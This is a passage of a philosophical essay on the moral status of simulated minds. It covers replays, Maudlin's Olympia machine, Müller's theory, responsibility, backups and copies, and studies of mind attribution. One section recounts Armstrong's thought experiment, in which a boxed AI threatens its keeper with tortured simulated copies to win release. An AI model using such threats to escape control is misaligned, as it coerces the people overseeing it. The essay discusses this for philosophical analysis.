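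Replays are harder to judge. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* sets out five cases:

- Someone kidnaps John Smith, tortures him and restores him to exactly the state he was in before.
- Someone scans his brain and simulates ten seconds of torture.
- A computer loads the stored states of that simulation into memory, each overwriting the last.
- The computer does the same with encrypted states, and nobody has the key.
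- The encryption is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so the computer is in effect writing random numbers to memory.

The first case is plainly wrong and the last is harmless, but it is hard to say where between them the wrong stops. The replay is also less far-fetched than it may sound. The post estimates that storing one byte for each of the brain's 120 trillion connections every millisecond would take 120 petabytes per second of experience, an enormous but conceivable amount.

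Several commenters would draw the line between a simulation, in which each state produces the next, and a replay, in which the disk supplies every state. They add that the torture did happen, when somebody first computed the states. If that is right, Iris is watching a real death when she watches a recording of an earlier prediction, but she does not kill Tom again. Encrypting the recording makes no moral difference, because it was already harmless. One commenter was much less sure about homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each state still leads to the next, even though onlookers cannot read them, so it seems to belong with the full runs.

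Another commenter imagined an enormous table, found in space, that lists the state of John Smith's brain after any period of torture. Reading an entry through a telescope does not seem to hurt him. But a table could also cover only one region of his brain, one neuron, or a single logical operation, and the smaller the entries, the more work the user must do to combine them. At the level of single operations, looking up entries is a slow way of running the simulation. The commenter guessed that consulting a whole-brain table causes no further experience, while consulting tables for neurons probably causes some each time. Nobody in the discussion found a precise boundary between the two cases, and there may not be one.

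Iris might take a shortcut and simulate nobody, relying on her knowledge that most people with Mara's history of grudges attack on sight. Or she might simulate Mara alone. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests that simulators could skip the computations that involve suffering, guess their results and use "actors" instead. Mara would then meet a figure that screams like Tom but feels nothing. Mara is conscious, takes the figure for a man and tries to kill it, so the run contains an attempted murder with no victim. If Mara would relent on seeing real fear, the figure must imitate fear very well, which may be difficult without computing something close to a frightened mind.

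Finally, Iris might write "Would Mara kill Tom?" on a notepad and go home. The answer may be yes even though no killing has taken place, just as it may be true that an intact glass would break if someone dropped it.

### The djinn's calculations

Each change that Aguirre's vengeful djinn makes to its simulation of a suffering man looks harmless. The djinn does not understand the brain, so it plans to simulate the brain's matter instead. It tries classical physics first, then switches to quantum physics because it worries that the classical version may miss something. It writes down a wavefunction, the quantum description of the man and his surroundings, and advances it in small steps with Schrödinger's equation. It simulates a few seconds of ordinary life this way, then repeats the run with pain added. At this point the djinn has no doubt that the man is in agony.

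A quantum state keeps branching into different possibilities, and the djinn has been keeping one branch and discarding the rest. It has no good rule for when to discard branches, so it stops discarding them. It suits the djinn that it now has many versions of the man suffering in different ways.

The next change saves the most work. The djinn can rewrite the man's state as a sum of states with definite energies:

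ψ(*t*) = Σ *c*ₙ e^(−*iE*ₙ*t*/ħ) φₙ

Here φₙ is a state with energy *E*ₙ, *c*ₙ is its weight in the sum, and ħ is a constant of physics. Over time, each weight only rotates, at a steady rate. Finding the energy states takes a huge calculation, called diagonalising a matrix, but the djinn has to do it only once. It can then find the man's state at noon by putting noon into the formula, without calculating his state at one minute to noon.

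The djinn wonders how many moments it has to calculate for the man to suffer. If it calculates only a tenth of them, he might suffer a tenth as much, or one moment might be enough if he remembers suffering in it. The djinn also asks whether the suffering begins when it evaluates the formula, when it finishes the diagonalisation, or one step before that. But diagonalising a matrix only describes the same state in different terms, like changing the coordinates on a map. The suffering would then have to begin as soon as the djinn chose a starting state and a law of motion, before it calculated anything. The djinn then accidentally imagines a slightly different wavefunction, in which the man is very happy. If choosing the mathematics were enough, this would have filled his life with joy, and the djinn doubts that it has such power.

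The story is a good objection to the idea that mathematically equivalent calculations must have the same moral weight. It is a weaker objection to the idea that simulations can suffer, because equivalent calculations can be different processes. Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one passes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total, 5,050, without those steps. If experience requires each state of a brain to bring about the next, there was no longer a victim once the djinn began to calculate each moment separately from the starting state. After that it was only producing snapshots of a man in pain. This answer depends on that view of experience, which needs its own defence.

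### Machinery that never moves

Another way to tell a run from a replay is by what would have happened under different conditions. If Tom had ducked, the simulated Mara would have aimed lower, while a recording of her would not have changed. But Tom didn't duck, and it would be strange if the difference between a murder and a film of one depended on something that never happened.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, used this oddity to argue against the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness. His first machine, Klara, runs a program that supposedly produces a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. At every step the machine checks a trough, may fill or empty it, and moves to another.

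He then designs a simpler machine called Olympia. He lines up the troughs in the order Klara visits them on one particular run, and where Klara visits the same trough twice, he uses two troughs joined by a pipe. A simple arm can then sweep from left to right, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara did. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it is only replaying Klara's run.

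Next he puts a float in each trough and chains it to a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood between the copy's gears holds it frozen at the matching stage. If a trough contains something unexpected, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block and that copy takes over. Olympia now responds correctly to every possible arrangement of the troughs, so it is running Klara's program. On the original run, however, no float moves and all the copies stand still.

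Computationalists have to say that the arm has no toothache on its own, since it computes nothing of interest, but does have one when attached to the motionless copies, even though exactly the same things happen in both cases. Maudlin adds that someone could slip a thin piece of metal into the gears of each copy, so that it touches nothing but would jam the copy if it ever started. The toothache would then have to vanish. It would also have to vanish on the day the chains became too rusty to pull out the blocks, although nothing ever pulls on them. He compares this to a pinball table from which someone removes pins that the ball never comes near. The ball takes the same path as before, and the missing pins don't help explain why.

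Maudlin allows that troughs and chains might feel pain and that a brain of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, so he is not relying on an intuition that they cannot. He thinks experience depends on what physically happens at the time, including which events cause which, and that a program is too abstract to guarantee the right kind of activity.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, developed the point with two robots. The first runs a program that supposedly gives it an experience of a red square, and the square never changes. Bishop deletes the program's unused branches one at a time until he has a second robot that passes through the same states in a fixed sequence. If only the first robot sees red, the experience must fade at some point during the deletions, although they removed only instructions that the robot never used. Bishop finds that implausible and concludes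 that the two robots have the same experience, if they have any. He then argues that almost any physical object, even a rock, passes through a series of states that someone could label as the robot's, so if the robot has experiences, the rock does too. He takes this to show that programs do not explain experience.

Chalmers objected that the second robot has lost all sensitivity to its input. Bishop answered that a faulty camera which always reported a red square would also make the first robot insensitive to the world, and that this would surely not change its experience. The two faults differ somewhat, since the robot with the faulty camera would still respond differently if its internal data changed. The step to the rock is weaker still, because each state of the clockwork robot brings about the next, while only an observer with a list of labels can find those states in a rock.

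Computationalists can reply in several ways. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) denies that Olympia is computing, because in a real computation the input is an active cause of what the machine does, and the contents of the troughs do not cause the arm's movements. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that whether a machine carries out a program depends on how its working parts themselves change. On his account, a machine can carry out a program for some inputs and not others, so it never needed the idle copies. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* concedes that Olympia computes, but puts machines that reproduce a pre-programmed series in a different class from ordinary computers. That class includes Turing's O-machines, which get some of their answers from an outside source instead of working them out.

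These positions agree that a Tom who is never run is not a victim. A prediction program might contain a branch in which Mara finds Tom at home and kills him, but when the program runs, she finds the house empty. The machine contains the instructions for Tom's death but never executes them. Maudlin finds no victim because there is no activity, and Klein finds none because nothing in the machine changes in the relevant way. Anyone who counts this Tom as a victim would have to hold that unused instructions matter, which the Olympia example makes hard to believe.

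They differ more over replays. If the input must be an active cause, a replay contains no new victim. Maudlin's emphasis on causes also favours this conclusion, since Tom's wound does not cause his next state in an ordinary replay. Bishop's argument allows no difference between the run and the replay, so someone who accepts it must find a victim in both or in neither. Bishop chooses neither. Choosing both would imply that rocks contain victims too, and Iris could not spare any of these victims by switching off her computer.

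### Müller on simulations that only display

The physicist Markus Müller rejects the assumption, shared by almost everyone in this debate, that running a simulation matters more than leaving it unrun. *Law without law* (Müller 2019) proposes a theory in which an observer is a state rather than a physical object. The state is all the information in someone's memory and current perceptions, written as a string of ones and zeros. The theory's one postulate gives the chance that any such state will follow another. Roughly, the shorter the program that could generate a future state from the present one, the more likely that future is. No one can create or destroy a string of digits, so in his view starting a simulation brings nobody into existence and stopping it kills nobody.

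Müller argues that running a closed simulation does not change a simulated creature's own chance of suffering. A simulation is closed if it takes in nothing from outside after it starts, except perhaps random digits. He imagines Alice, a simulated guinea pig who is happily eating cabbage and whom the program is about to put through a painful medical procedure. Early in a closed run, Alice's own chance of suffering may be close to zero whatever appears on the screen. If the run continues for long enough, her chance comes to match what the simulation shows. But it would have been just as high if nobody had run the program, because it depends on the mathematical fact that a simple process leads to that state. Running the program "merely displays" her world, much as watching a documentary about a war does not change what happens to the soldiers.

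In an open simulation, however, programmers who keep intervening or talk to Alice become part of the process that determines her future, and torturing her is a real crime. Müller advises programmers not to talk to their simulations, and to be nice if they do.

If Müller is right, Iris did nothing wrong as long as she started the run and left it alone. This doesn't excuse Mara. Müller accepts that one observer can raise another's chance of suffering by beating him up, so Mara can still harm Tom within their world. She could harm him even if nobody ran that world, as long as it was a definite mathematical process and not just a few sentences about a murder. People who think that all possible worlds exist must say something similar.

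The documentary is a poor comparison, though, because the soldiers suffered in a war that took place whether or not anyone filmed it. The comparison works only if Alice's suffering also takes place whether or not anyone runs the simulation. The only reason to think it does is Müller's postulate, which he hopes to support indirectly by deriving familiar features of physics from it. His argument also works best for a simple world that runs for a long time, but Iris starts from a detailed scan of a particular woman and needs only an afternoon. Someone who relied on this theory to justify torturing simulated people would be imposing a large risk on them.

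### Thinking that this may be only a hypothetical

The people inside a prediction may suspect that they are simulated. In a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of AI, an AI locked inside a computer asks its keeper to release it. It threatens that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Every copy will start in the situation he was in five minutes ago, and the AI asks how sure he is that he isn't one of them.

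Every copy has the keeper's memories and hears the same threat. If there are a million copies, and he thinks he is equally likely to be the original or any one of them, his chance of being the original is about one in a million. Many people who discussed the case would still switch the machine off. They argued that an AI that could copy such a keeper could also foresee that he would switch it off, and would have no reason to threaten him. Others doubted that an AI could reconstruct a man from a typed conversation.

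The keeper and his copies have the same evidence, so any reasoning that persuades a copy will also persuade the original. The same is true of Mara and her simulation. Suppose that Mara, about to strike, tells herself that this may be only a hypothetical and that killing Tom would therefore not count. If the simulated Mara kills for that reason, the real Mara will too when she faces a real man. Iris's prediction is useful only because the real and simulated Mara choose alike.

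The excuse also undermines itself. If nobody had run the scene, nobody would be having Mara's thought, so on most views she can rule out an unrun hypothetical by noticing that she is thinking. She may still be in a prediction that was run, but then the run contains at least one mind detailed enough to worry about its situation, which is some reason to suspect that it contains another.

Suppose she is 90% sure that she is in a prediction, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Tom has a mind if she is. The probability that her blow will kill someone is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5), or 55%. Even if she were certain that forecasters never give simulated victims minds, the probability would still be 10%, which is too high.

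In his 2001 essay *How to Live in a Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson advised people who might be simulated to care less about others, live more for today and try to be entertaining, other things being equal. A simulation may be short and may leave out most of the world, so there may be no retirement to save for and no distant poor to help. This gives some reason to neglect people far away, but much less reason for a man standing in front of Mara to disregard her, since a simulator would have most reason to simulate nearby people in detail.

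*Karma Tests* recommends the opposite from the same starting point. Simulators might want to see how the strong treat the weak when they think nobody can stop them, and might reward the kind ones with resources in the outside world. A commenter asked how anyone could know what the simulators value, since they might be crystal people who care only about whether anyone breaks rocks. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to Hanson's advice about being entertaining. Mara cannot decide how to treat Tom by guessing what unknown simulators like, but she can see that he is afraid.

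### Who answers for the killing

Once the run is over, the real Mara, the simulated Mara and Iris might each have something to answer for.

The real Mara was at home the whole time and killed nobody. If the prediction was accurate, it showed that she would kill Tom in certain circumstances, which may be damning about her character. But she might never have faced those circumstances, and might have spent her life avoiding them. The simulated Mara shares her past only up to the scan. If the real Mara hears the result, she has a strong reason to stay away from Tom, and would be more to blame if she then went looking for him.

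The simulated Mara did kill someone, out of malice, but she may have an excuse that ordinary murderers lack, because Iris chose the meeting, the weapon and the moment in Mara's life at which the simulation began. In a well-known example by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, a man called Plum kills a man called White. In the first version, scientists control Plum's mind directly, and in the second they program him in advance. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him what he is, and in the last he is the product of ordinary causes. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between the versions. He argues that if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the last, and neither is anyone else whose acts were made inevitable by earlier causes.

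Simulation provides an opposing argument, that manipulation does not rule out responsibility. If we are in a simulation, we are manipulated, because someone set the starting conditions and the rules from which our acts follow. But we would still be responsible, since we would still deliberate, act, and resent or thank one another. This argument assumes that we are in fact simulated, but Mara's case does not need that assumption, because the story already makes her a simulation.

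Someone who is convinced that Plum is innocent can reply that simulated people are innocent too. But simulating Mara differs from manipulating Plum. Pereboom's scientists want White dead and arrange for Plum to kill him. Iris wants to find out what Mara will do, so the simulated Mara's choice has to come from Mara's own character and reasons. If Iris forced the choice, she would learn nothing about the real Mara. The simulated Mara is therefore about as responsible as the real one would have been in the same situation. It would be different if Iris kept adjusting the simulated Mara's temper and rerunning the scene until the simulated Mara committed murder.

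Holding Mara responsible does not clear Iris, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. If Iris had good reason to think a full run would contain conscious people, she was at least reckless, because she created a man and put him in front of someone she suspected would kill him. That is like locking a stranger in a room with a violent prisoner to see what happens. Her act may not be evil on theories that look to motives, since she need not have felt any malice. It is worse if a shortcut would have given her the same answer, and worse still if she ran the scene a thousand times to get an accurate percentage. If she had no reason to suspect that anyone was there, she is like the man who fired into the bushes.

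Iris also has to decide what to do with the run once she has her answer. If she switches it off, she stops Mara and everyone else in the town, and she may end far more lives than Mara did. She could save the final state and promise to restart it one day, but that would spare them only if people survive as copies.

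## Whether a killing is undone if the victim lives on as a copy

Suppose Iris backs up everyone in the town once an hour. Mara kills Tom at noon, and his latest backup is from eleven. If Iris runs the backup, a man wakes who remembers Tom's childhood, answers to his name and has no memory of the last hour. Assume he is conscious. The townspeople may feel that what Mara did was bad but not final. In the survival version of the case, they believe something like this and later learn that nobody woke.

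Whether his waking would have made the killing less wrong depends on why killing is wrong at all.

### What killing takes from its victim

Don Marquis argued in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989) that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, meaning the experiences, projects and pleasures that would have filled the rest of his life. On this account, Tom keeps nearly all of his future if the copy who wakes is Tom, but loses all of it if the copy is a new person who starts out with Tom's memories and has a future of his own.

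Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that how bad a death is for the victim depends on how much good it takes away and on how closely the victim is connected, through memory, character and intention, to the later self who would have enjoyed that good. A newborn baby has more years ahead than a student does, but hardly any such connection to the person who would live them, so McMahan thinks death is worse for the student. A copy who lacks only an hour of Tom's memories seems closely connected to Tom in these ways. McMahan would still deny that Tom has this kind of stake in the copy's future, because he thinks that requires enough of the same brain to survive. Someone who rejects that requirement but accepts the rest of McMahan's account can conclude that the copy preserves almost everything Tom had reason to care about.

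McMahan also doesn't think that the size of the loss determines how wrong it is to kill a person. A man of eighty loses less by being killed than a man of twenty does, but McMahan holds that both murders are equally wrong because both violate the respect that people are owed. Accounts based on rights lead to a similar conclusion. Tom wanted to live and had a right not to be killed by Mara. Having a backup doesn't cancel that right, just as insuring a car doesn't give a thief permission to take it.

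Tom's consent, however, would make a difference. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) imagines "faxing" people to Mars. One machine scans the traveller, another builds a duplicate on Mars, and somebody then has to decide whether to shoot the original painlessly. If travellers know about the shooting and still agree to go, the attendant who fires does to their bodies what Mara did to Tom's. Some people would still call the attendant a murderer, but the travellers' consent, rather than the existence of a duplicate, gives a view based on the victim's will a reason to treat the two cases differently.

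### Forty years and one hour

Tom expected to live another forty years. The table adds up the years ahead for him and for anyone copied from him, assuming a copy lives as long as he would have.

| Situation | Mara spares Tom | Mara kills Tom |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 40 | 0 |
| A backup that Iris runs only if he dies | 40 | 40 |
| A copy who is already living elsewhere | 80 | 40 |

In the middle row, if the restored man is Tom, he lost one hour in 350,000 to the killing, besides whatever he suffered. If the restored man is someone else, Tom lost all forty years, and the total stays the same only because another man received forty. In the last row, the copy would have had his forty years anyway, so they cannot make up for Tom's. If we judge the killing by years lost, a file on a disk is a better defence for Mara than a living duplicate, which is surprising because the duplicate seems the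 surer form of survival.

The middle row also has a difficulty, because the man who wakes continues Tom's life from eleven, not from noon. In the hour between, Tom may have learned that his wife was pregnant or decided to forgive his brother, and he spent the end of it afraid of Mara. No one continues the life of the man who felt that fear. He and the restored man are more like twins whose lives separated at eleven.

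### Reasons to think a copy lessens the wrong

Robin Hanson plays down such partings. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he describes an economy of emulated workers who make short-lived copies of themselves, called spurs, to do a few hours' work and then end. He expects many of them to see this as much like forgetting an afternoon. People who drink too much at a party may remember nothing the next day, and nobody treats that as a death. But Hanson's workers would be the winners of fierce competition, in which those who minded ending would lose out to those who didn't, so their calm might be poor evidence about whether anything bad happens to a spur. Unlike Tom, who never agreed to anything, a spur also remembers agreeing to the arrangement that morning.

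Aaronson opposes any "irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives, adaptations, or ideas", except perhaps by their owner. He considers it worse the more valuable the thing was, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. On this principle, murder is wrong, as are hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria. Deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be murder, but if other copies remain, the deleted one can be restored and the deletion is "at worst like property damage". This exception would never apply to ordinary people if biological brains cannot be copied well enough, a possibility he explores but treats as an open scientific question. He adopts the principle partly because it requires no view about whether emulations are conscious.

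This principle explains why a backup matters, but it wrongly treats the loss as society's rather than the victim's. According to Aaronson, deleting the last copy is murder because it deprives the rest of society of unique knowledge and experience. By that reasoning, murdering a hermit whose memories would never reach anyone else would be a smaller loss, although his life may matter to him as much as anyone's does. The principle also doesn't account for Tom's terror. If Mara tortured him for an hour and Iris then restored him from his eleven o'clock backup, the only knowledge lost would be that of the torture.

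Derek Parfit's argument concerns Tom's own interests. In *Reasons and Persons*, surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake with his memories and character. The man cannot be both patients, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one. Parfit concludes that the man is neither, but denies that this is like dying. Kent (2019) quotes him in *Replication Ethics* as writing, "Two does not equal zero." For Parfit, what matters in survival is that someone in the future is psychologically continuous with the man. Both patients are, and Parfit considers this about as good as ordinary survival.

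Kent, a physicist, notices that Parfit never explains why division isn't much better than the man surviving alone, since the two patients together will live twice as many years. Parfit mentions the doubling as a possible reason to prefer division, then gives it little weight. If a second forty years adds little, losing it may be only a small loss, and the last row of the table would then overstate what Mara did to Tom in the case where he had a living duplicate.

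Parfit also considered a man in Tom's position. A scanner sends the man's pattern to Mars, where a healthy replica wakes, but the scan damages the man's own heart and leaves him only days to live. Parfit thought that even this man should regard his situation as about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted this is hard to believe. If he is right, Tom at noon had much less to fear than he supposed. That alone wouldn't entitle Mara to make use of the fact. Surgeons who divided a man's brain without asking him would wrong him badly even if he ended up no worse off.

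### Whether identical minds count twice

In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom asks the narrower question of whether two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and sets aside whether there would be one person or two.

Bostrom's main argument concerns copying a brain that is in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain to the world, so making it isn't wrong as far as suffering goes. By the same reasoning, torturing a man would be harmless if his brain merely entered a state that another brain had already been in. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that a duplicate somewhere could make torture any less wrong.

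Bostrom then argues that duplicates are unavoidable. Current evidence suggests that the universe is infinite, and random physical processes have some chance, however tiny, of producing a human brain in any given state. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state therefore occurs somewhere, whatever anyone here does. Under Unification, nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure, because each one exists already. Nor could anyone learn much from observation, since there would be just one experience of each possible kind, and experiences of mistaken instrument readings would be no rarer than experiences of correct ones. Under Unification, a person's brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, on entering a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34. Bostrom takes these consequences as reason to accept Duplication.

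The argument is convincing about torture, since a pain-free duplicate elsewhere does nothing about the victim's pain while it lasts. Killing is different because death is bad mostly for what it prevents, and a copy may go on to do some of those things. A person can accept that two Toms have two sets of experiences and still think the second set adds little value. Kent calls the view that it adds none "replication futility", and the milder view that it adds less than a different life would "replication inferiority". He is drawn to both. A universe with a billion identical emulations of one woman seems to him a poorer achievement than one with a billion different people. He also argues that near-duplicates must be discounted too, because a slight change of colour in one copy's vision could hardly restore the missing value. Nobody has a measure of how different two lives must be for each to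 count in full.

Wei Dai tests this intuition more sharply in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. You learn that you live in a simulation, and that a hundred identical copies of it are running in step on separate computers. The organisation in charge is almost out of money, and you get to choose between two plans. The first shuts down ninety-nine copies and keeps one going until the end of the universe. The second has a 1% chance of saving all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both plans save one copy on average, so someone who counts every copy equally should be indifferent. Dai prefers the first and guesses that most people would too. He concludes that destroying extra copies does little harm as long as one lives on.

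A simpler explanation is that people want insurance. A commenter on *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* suggests that a second identical simulation is worth having in case something destroys the first. If each of two computers has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. Deleting one copy raises the chance of total loss to 1%, which is wrong but far less serious than murder. This explanation still assumes that people mainly want at least one copy to survive, so it supports Dai's intuition more than it undermines it.

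Tom's killing differs from Dai's shutdown in an important way, because Tom and his duplicate stop having the same experiences once Mara attacks. Only Tom has a knife coming towards him. In Dai's shutdown, the ninety-nine copies vanish in an instant, and none of them experiences anything that the survivor doesn't.

Even counting the copies is difficult. Kent asks why a single computer shouldn't count as several, since we can imagine each of its wires split lengthwise. Bostrom answers that an imaginary line changes nothing, because current could still cross it to get round an obstruction, and the machine works as a whole. If someone slides a sheet of insulation along the line, however, each half could behave differently from the other if its inputs changed, so he counts two streams of experience. On this view, unplugging one half would be maintenance before the insulation goes in and might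 be a killing afterwards, though the current in the other half flows exactly as before. Anyone persuaded by Maudlin that experience cannot depend on parts that are never used will doubt that the insulation could matter so much.

The infinite universe also creates a problem for Dai's intuition. If any exact duplicate is enough to soften a killing, then no murderer has ever done much harm, because every victim has duplicates in distant galaxies who escape. Requiring the copy to come from the victim, as Iris's backup came from Tom, would rule out these chance duplicates. That is a sensible condition on survival, but it doesn't quite match what people feel. Branches of a quantum universe also share a past, yet Dai says the thought of living on in another branch comforts him much less than a copy on another computer, and he has no theory of why.

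### Survival in other possible worlds

Modal realism, which the philosopher David Lewis defended in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), implies the most surviving versions of a victim. It holds that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. These worlds are as real as ours but have no connection to it in space or time. On this view, to say that Tom might have lived to eighty is to say that in some other world a man very like him, his counterpart, does so.

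In *Theories of Actuality*, Robert Adams (1974) had already asked why, on such a view, anybody should avoid doing evil, since the same evils will happen in some other world if they don't happen in this one. Mara could say that Tom dies in some worlds and lives in others, and that she only affected which kind she was in. The forum post *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* argues more generally that if all possible people matter, and nobody can change what is possible, then nobody can change what matters. The post takes this as a reason to doubt that there are many worlds. A commenter replies that what people care about is no evidence of how many worlds there are.

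Lewis agreed that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, since it could not have been, but he denied that decent people want this. Of the evils in other worlds he wrote, "They aren't your evils." A man who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody will win and wants the winner to be himself. Likewise, someone who wants not to do evil wants something about herself, and she can achieve it.

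The philosopher Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, accepts this for lotteries but finds it strange as an account of morality, which often requires people to care about what happens far away. He replies that the objection misunderstands what modal realism means. If the theory is right, "my counterpart spares Tom in another world" means only that Mara could have spared him, which does not excuse her. If no counterpart of hers had spared Tom, she could not have done so, and there would be nothing to blame her for.

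Cresswell tests this on a case from Mark Heller, who thinks the objection succeeds. Roz can easily save a drowning child, and plainly ought to. Suppose, though, that another child is drowning on a distant planet, and that an electron in Roz's brain is paired with one in the brain of the only possible rescuer there, so that exactly one of the two women will act. One child will then live and one will drown whatever Roz does, and Heller thinks she may have no clear duty. He believes modal realism puts everyone in this position. Cresswell replies that the planet is part of the actual world, and whether it exists is a question of fact, whereas talk of other worlds merely restates what is possible. On the analysis he uses, someone ought to do something if one of the worlds open to her in which she does it is better than any in which she doesn't. That can be true of Mara whatever kind of thing worlds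 turn out to be.

Cresswell concedes that critics may be right to doubt that Lewis can keep his worlds so separate from remote regions of this one. Even then, Tom's counterpart would be poor consolation. The counterpart's memories come from his own life, which ran alongside Tom's, and were not inherited from Tom. He would have lived just as long if Tom had never existed.

### When nobody woke

Suppose the town has accepted that Tom lives on. Anyone who thinks, as Todd Calder does, that evil requires significant harm might then decide that the killing was not evil, because Tom lost only an hour and had a terrible fright. The town later discovers that Tom was never restored. The letters that arrived in his name came from a program that predicts what he would have written, or the "restoration" was only a scenario in Iris's notes. His supposed survival therefore no longer makes the killing less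 serious. Mara took forty years from Tom when she struck, and the town was mistaken to think otherwise.

How much worse this makes Mara look depends on what she believed. If she knew nothing of any backup, she meant to end Tom's life for good, and did. Even if he had really been restored, she would have been like someone who stabs a man whom surgeons then save. If she sincerely expected him to wake, she is more like someone who pushes a man off a bridge believing there is a net below. She did not intend his death in the full sense, but she should have looked. If she knew that one backup in twenty fails, she was exposing him to an expected loss of two years, as well as to the fall itself.

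Believing that the victim lives on has never been much of an excuse for murder. For centuries most Europeans thought that innocent people went on to something better after death, and they still hanged murderers.

The backup might also have been genuine at noon and lost later. A technician who wipes the disk on Wednesday, before Iris has used it, destroys Tom's last chance and may share the blame for his death. Mara still bears some of the blame, since Tom needed rescuing only because of her. But this is one of the few cases in which a later event, and not just what people learn later, affects how much harm a killing did.

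A stranger discovery would be that the copy is alive and well but isn't Tom. Parfit thought that identity involves no further fact beyond psychological continuity. Kent is less sure that science will never find one, and compares identity to fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, a society could reasonably have held that a child's father was the man who acted as one and was treated as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact, which some people care about a great deal and others hardly at all. A future science of consciousness might similarly show that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on an ordinary computer is never a person's successor. The restored man would still be a person, and killing him would be a second murder. Whether his existence still counted in Mara's favour would depend on whether Tom had reason to care about being the same person or, as Parfit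 thought, only about what usually comes with it.

Some claims that the victim survives rest on a theory, not on a copy. Müller, for example, holds that stopping a simulation kills nobody. In a revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, Sienicki (2026) stresses that this is a prediction of one unproven framework, and that even if true, it concerns which experiences are likely to follow, not whom it is permissible to switch off.

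### A victim with ten minutes left

Investigators might instead find that Iris had scheduled the town to shut down at ten past twelve. In that case, the forty years Tom seemed to have ahead of him were hypothetical, and Mara deprived him of only ten minutes.

Under settled criminal law, killing someone who would soon have died anyway can still be murder. In 1957, at the trial of an English doctor accused of killing an elderly patient, the judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks or months was just as much murder as cutting it short by years. Most people would say the same of minutes. A man who shoots a prisoner on the way to the gallows out of private hatred has murdered him.

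Marquis's account has more trouble here, because it measures the wrong by the future the victim would otherwise have had. Its defender can say that ten minutes is still a future, and that a man might finish a letter or say goodbye to his daughter in that time. He can add that if there was a one-in-ten chance that Iris would relent and leave the town running for good, Mara took four expected years from Tom. But if the shutdown was certain and Tom would have slept until then, the account implies that she took almost nothing. The account may be right about how much Tom lost but wrong about how seriously Mara wronged him.

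Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise also excuses too many people. Mara can say that Iris was about to end Tom's life anyway. If Iris knew that Mara would strike at noon, Iris can say that her shutdown took nothing from Tom because he was already dead. Tom has lost forty healthy years, yet apparently nobody took them from him. One could instead ask what Mara and Iris did together, or stop measuring the wrong by the loss and say, as McMahan does of people generally, that Tom was owed the same respect in his last ten minutes as at any other time. In any case, Mara's malice is unaffected, because she thought she was taking forty years from him.

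What Iris does at ten past twelve also matters. If she saves the town instead of erasing it, and restarts it from that moment a century later, the other inhabitants will carry on without noticing a gap. But Tom will be lying dead where Mara left him, and unless Iris goes back to the eleven o'clock backup, the killing will have deprived him of the forty years after all.

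## Why the act goes on seeming evil, and how far to trust that

Suppose investigators convince the whole town that Tom never had a mind. Some of those who saw him die will probably still feel that Mara did something terrible to him, and a few may take that feeling as a sign that the investigators are wrong. Psychologists have studied similar reactions, usually with a robot in Tom's place, and some of their results suggest that the feeling is poor evidence about whether Tom had a mind.

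### The harm-made mind

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found in *The Harm-Made Mind* that people see more of a mind in something unconscious when somebody harms it on purpose. In one story, a nurse deliberately unplugs the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. People who read it credited the patient with more of a mind than people who read that the nurse did her job properly. The same happened with a corpse, and with a robot called George whom a scientist stabbed with a scalpel. Readers also became more willing to believe that the victims could feel pain and hunger, control themselves and plan for the future, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*.

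Four experiments had this result, but a fifth had the opposite. In the fifth, people read about Sharon, a fully conscious adult whose boss either abused her physically or behaved normally. Those who read about the abuse thought her less able to feel pain and saw less mind in her overall. Harm apparently makes people see more mind in a thing that seemed to have little or none, but less in a person who plainly has one.

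Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found the first effect again, but much smaller, in two close replications with 429 and 677 participants (*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*). Participants were randomly assigned to read that a scientist, Dr Richardson, either kept George's circuits oiled or stabbed George's sensors. In half of the stories George could detect and show emotions, and in the rest George had no emotional abilities. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

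| Average agreement that George can feel pain | Stabbed | Oiled |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, George shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First experiment, no emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second experiment, George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second experiment, no emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The stabbing raised the average in every row, but it accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the ratings. All the averages stayed well below the midpoint of 4, so participants generally still doubted that George felt pain.

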